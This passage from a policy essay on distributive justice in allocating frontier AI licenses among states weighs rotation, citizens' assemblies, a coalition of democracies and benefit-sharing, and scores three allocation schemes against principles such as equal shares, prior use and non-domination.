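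Rotation gives everyone a turn, but the turns may not be equally valuable. If five states shared a license in two-year turns, the last would wait eight years, or about 16 generations of models at Anthropic's recent pace. By then the first state might have a lead that the others could not close. Drawing lots for the order would give each state the same chance of going first, but it would not make the turns equally valuable.

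Rotation works better for positions that don't produce a model. Members of a joint project could take turns chairing its board, as EU countries do with the six-month presidency of the Council. They could also take turns holding the keys that can shut down the data center.

### Who may decide

Even a fair division can be unjust if the wrong people impose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate. Blocking sunlight might change India's monsoon, so a decision to do it would need an inclusive global process to be legitimate. The case for such a process is at least as strong for frontier AI if a failure could kill people in every country.

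A common principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This doesn't require giving every state a veto, since any one of 193 states could then block any license. But an agreement between only the United States and China would leave out the governments of nearly four-fifths of the world's people.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of developers and governments. The essay treats the AI race as two linked stag hunts, one between companies and one between countries, so the players need verification and a witness they all trust. Outside evaluators can't fill that role if the labs engage them and set the risk thresholds, because a rival government would have no reason to believe the results.

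If organizers drew 1,000 assembly members at random from the world's population, about 180 would come from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. Americans might reject an assembly in which they had 4% of the seats, and Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government. Secret ballots and meetings in a neutral country would reduce that pressure, but members could still face retaliation when they returned home.

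Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to worldwide democratic control. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an international AGI project. Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to 100 million voters adds far more moral diversity than moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion. That is a reasonable argument about avoiding tyranny, but it doesn't address the objection that people outside the coalition face the same risk without a vote.

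Ordinary people in an assembly can judge how much risk is acceptable in return for cheaper medicine, or whether past use should count, but they are less well placed to compare two developers' security systems. The assembly could therefore set the maximum total risk and the principles of allocation, and leave the licensing authority to choose the holders. Governments would probably not agree to be bound by the assembly's recommendations, but the treaty could make them vote publicly on each one and give reasons for any they reject.

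### Scoring three allocations

The table compares three allocations before any separate benefit package:

- **Incumbents only:** the five American developers that clearly pass the lenient criteria get free licenses.
- **Divided licenses:** the United States and China get two each, and about eight smaller states share one.
- **Joint project:** nine founding states own most of a single project, with 10% reserved for non-members, as in MacAskill's plan.

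| Principle | Incumbents only | Divided licenses | Joint project | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares by state | Weak | Partial | Partial | Several states hold a share in the last two |
| Equal shares by person | Weak | Partial | Weak | The joint project's founders have 9% of the world's people |
| Priority to the worst off | Weak | Weak | Partial | Only the reserve is meant for outsiders |
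| Sufficiency | Weak | Weak | Weak | None guarantees anyone enough |
| Reward for contribution | Partial | Weak | Partial | Dividing by country ignores who did the work |
| Prior use | Strong | Partial | Weak | The joint project replaces most incumbents |
| Common heritage | Weak | Weak | Partial | Only the reserve gives outsiders a standing claim |
| Non-domination | Weak | Partial | Weak | Rival powers can check each other |
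| A say for those at risk | Weak | Partial | Weak | Divided licenses involve governments of more people |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because the principles overlap and are not equally important. The reserve looks more generous than it is. If it covered everyone outside the nine founding states, each person in a founding state would have a share about 65 times as large as that of each person elsewhere.

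Equality between persons, priority to the worst off, sufficiency and common heritage all count against giving the licenses to incumbents for free. They also all imply that benefits should reach people in countries without a license. Only prior use clearly favors the incumbents, and even Bovens would let that claim weaken over time.

The sharpest conflict is between sharing benefits, which the joint project does better, and preventing domination, which divided licenses do better. A treaty could fairly easily add a 10% reserve to divided licenses, but adding a rival to a single project would defeat its purpose. Negotiators should therefore choose an allocation mainly for how it distributes control, then add provisions for sharing benefits.

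### Whether benefits can make up for exclusion

Benefit-sharing can compensate a state for lost income. A small country with no prospective developer gives up little by renouncing a license, and it might prefer a reliable payment to a tiny share of a project. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, but they keep this separate from any right to decide how it is governed. A treaty could therefore fully satisfy the claim to material benefits and still violate the right to decide how the technology is governed.

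Payments can't plausibly compensate people for the risk. Under the mixed rule for the $10 billion pool, a state of 230 million people would receive $1.14 per person a year. If frontier development carried a 2% annual risk of killing everyone, accepting that sum for the risk would value a life at $57, while American regulators value one at more than $10 million. A license would not protect the state's people either, because they would face the same danger whether or not their government held one. Influence over how much risk license holders may take would help them.

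Payments do not end domination either, because a holder powerful enough to ignore the treaty could stop paying. Forethought would offer non-members major benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty, but would be reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power. A compromise would give all non-holders access to inspection findings and let a large majority of them order a temporary pause in training. Authoritarian governments would then have a share of the power to stop a project, but no control over its models.
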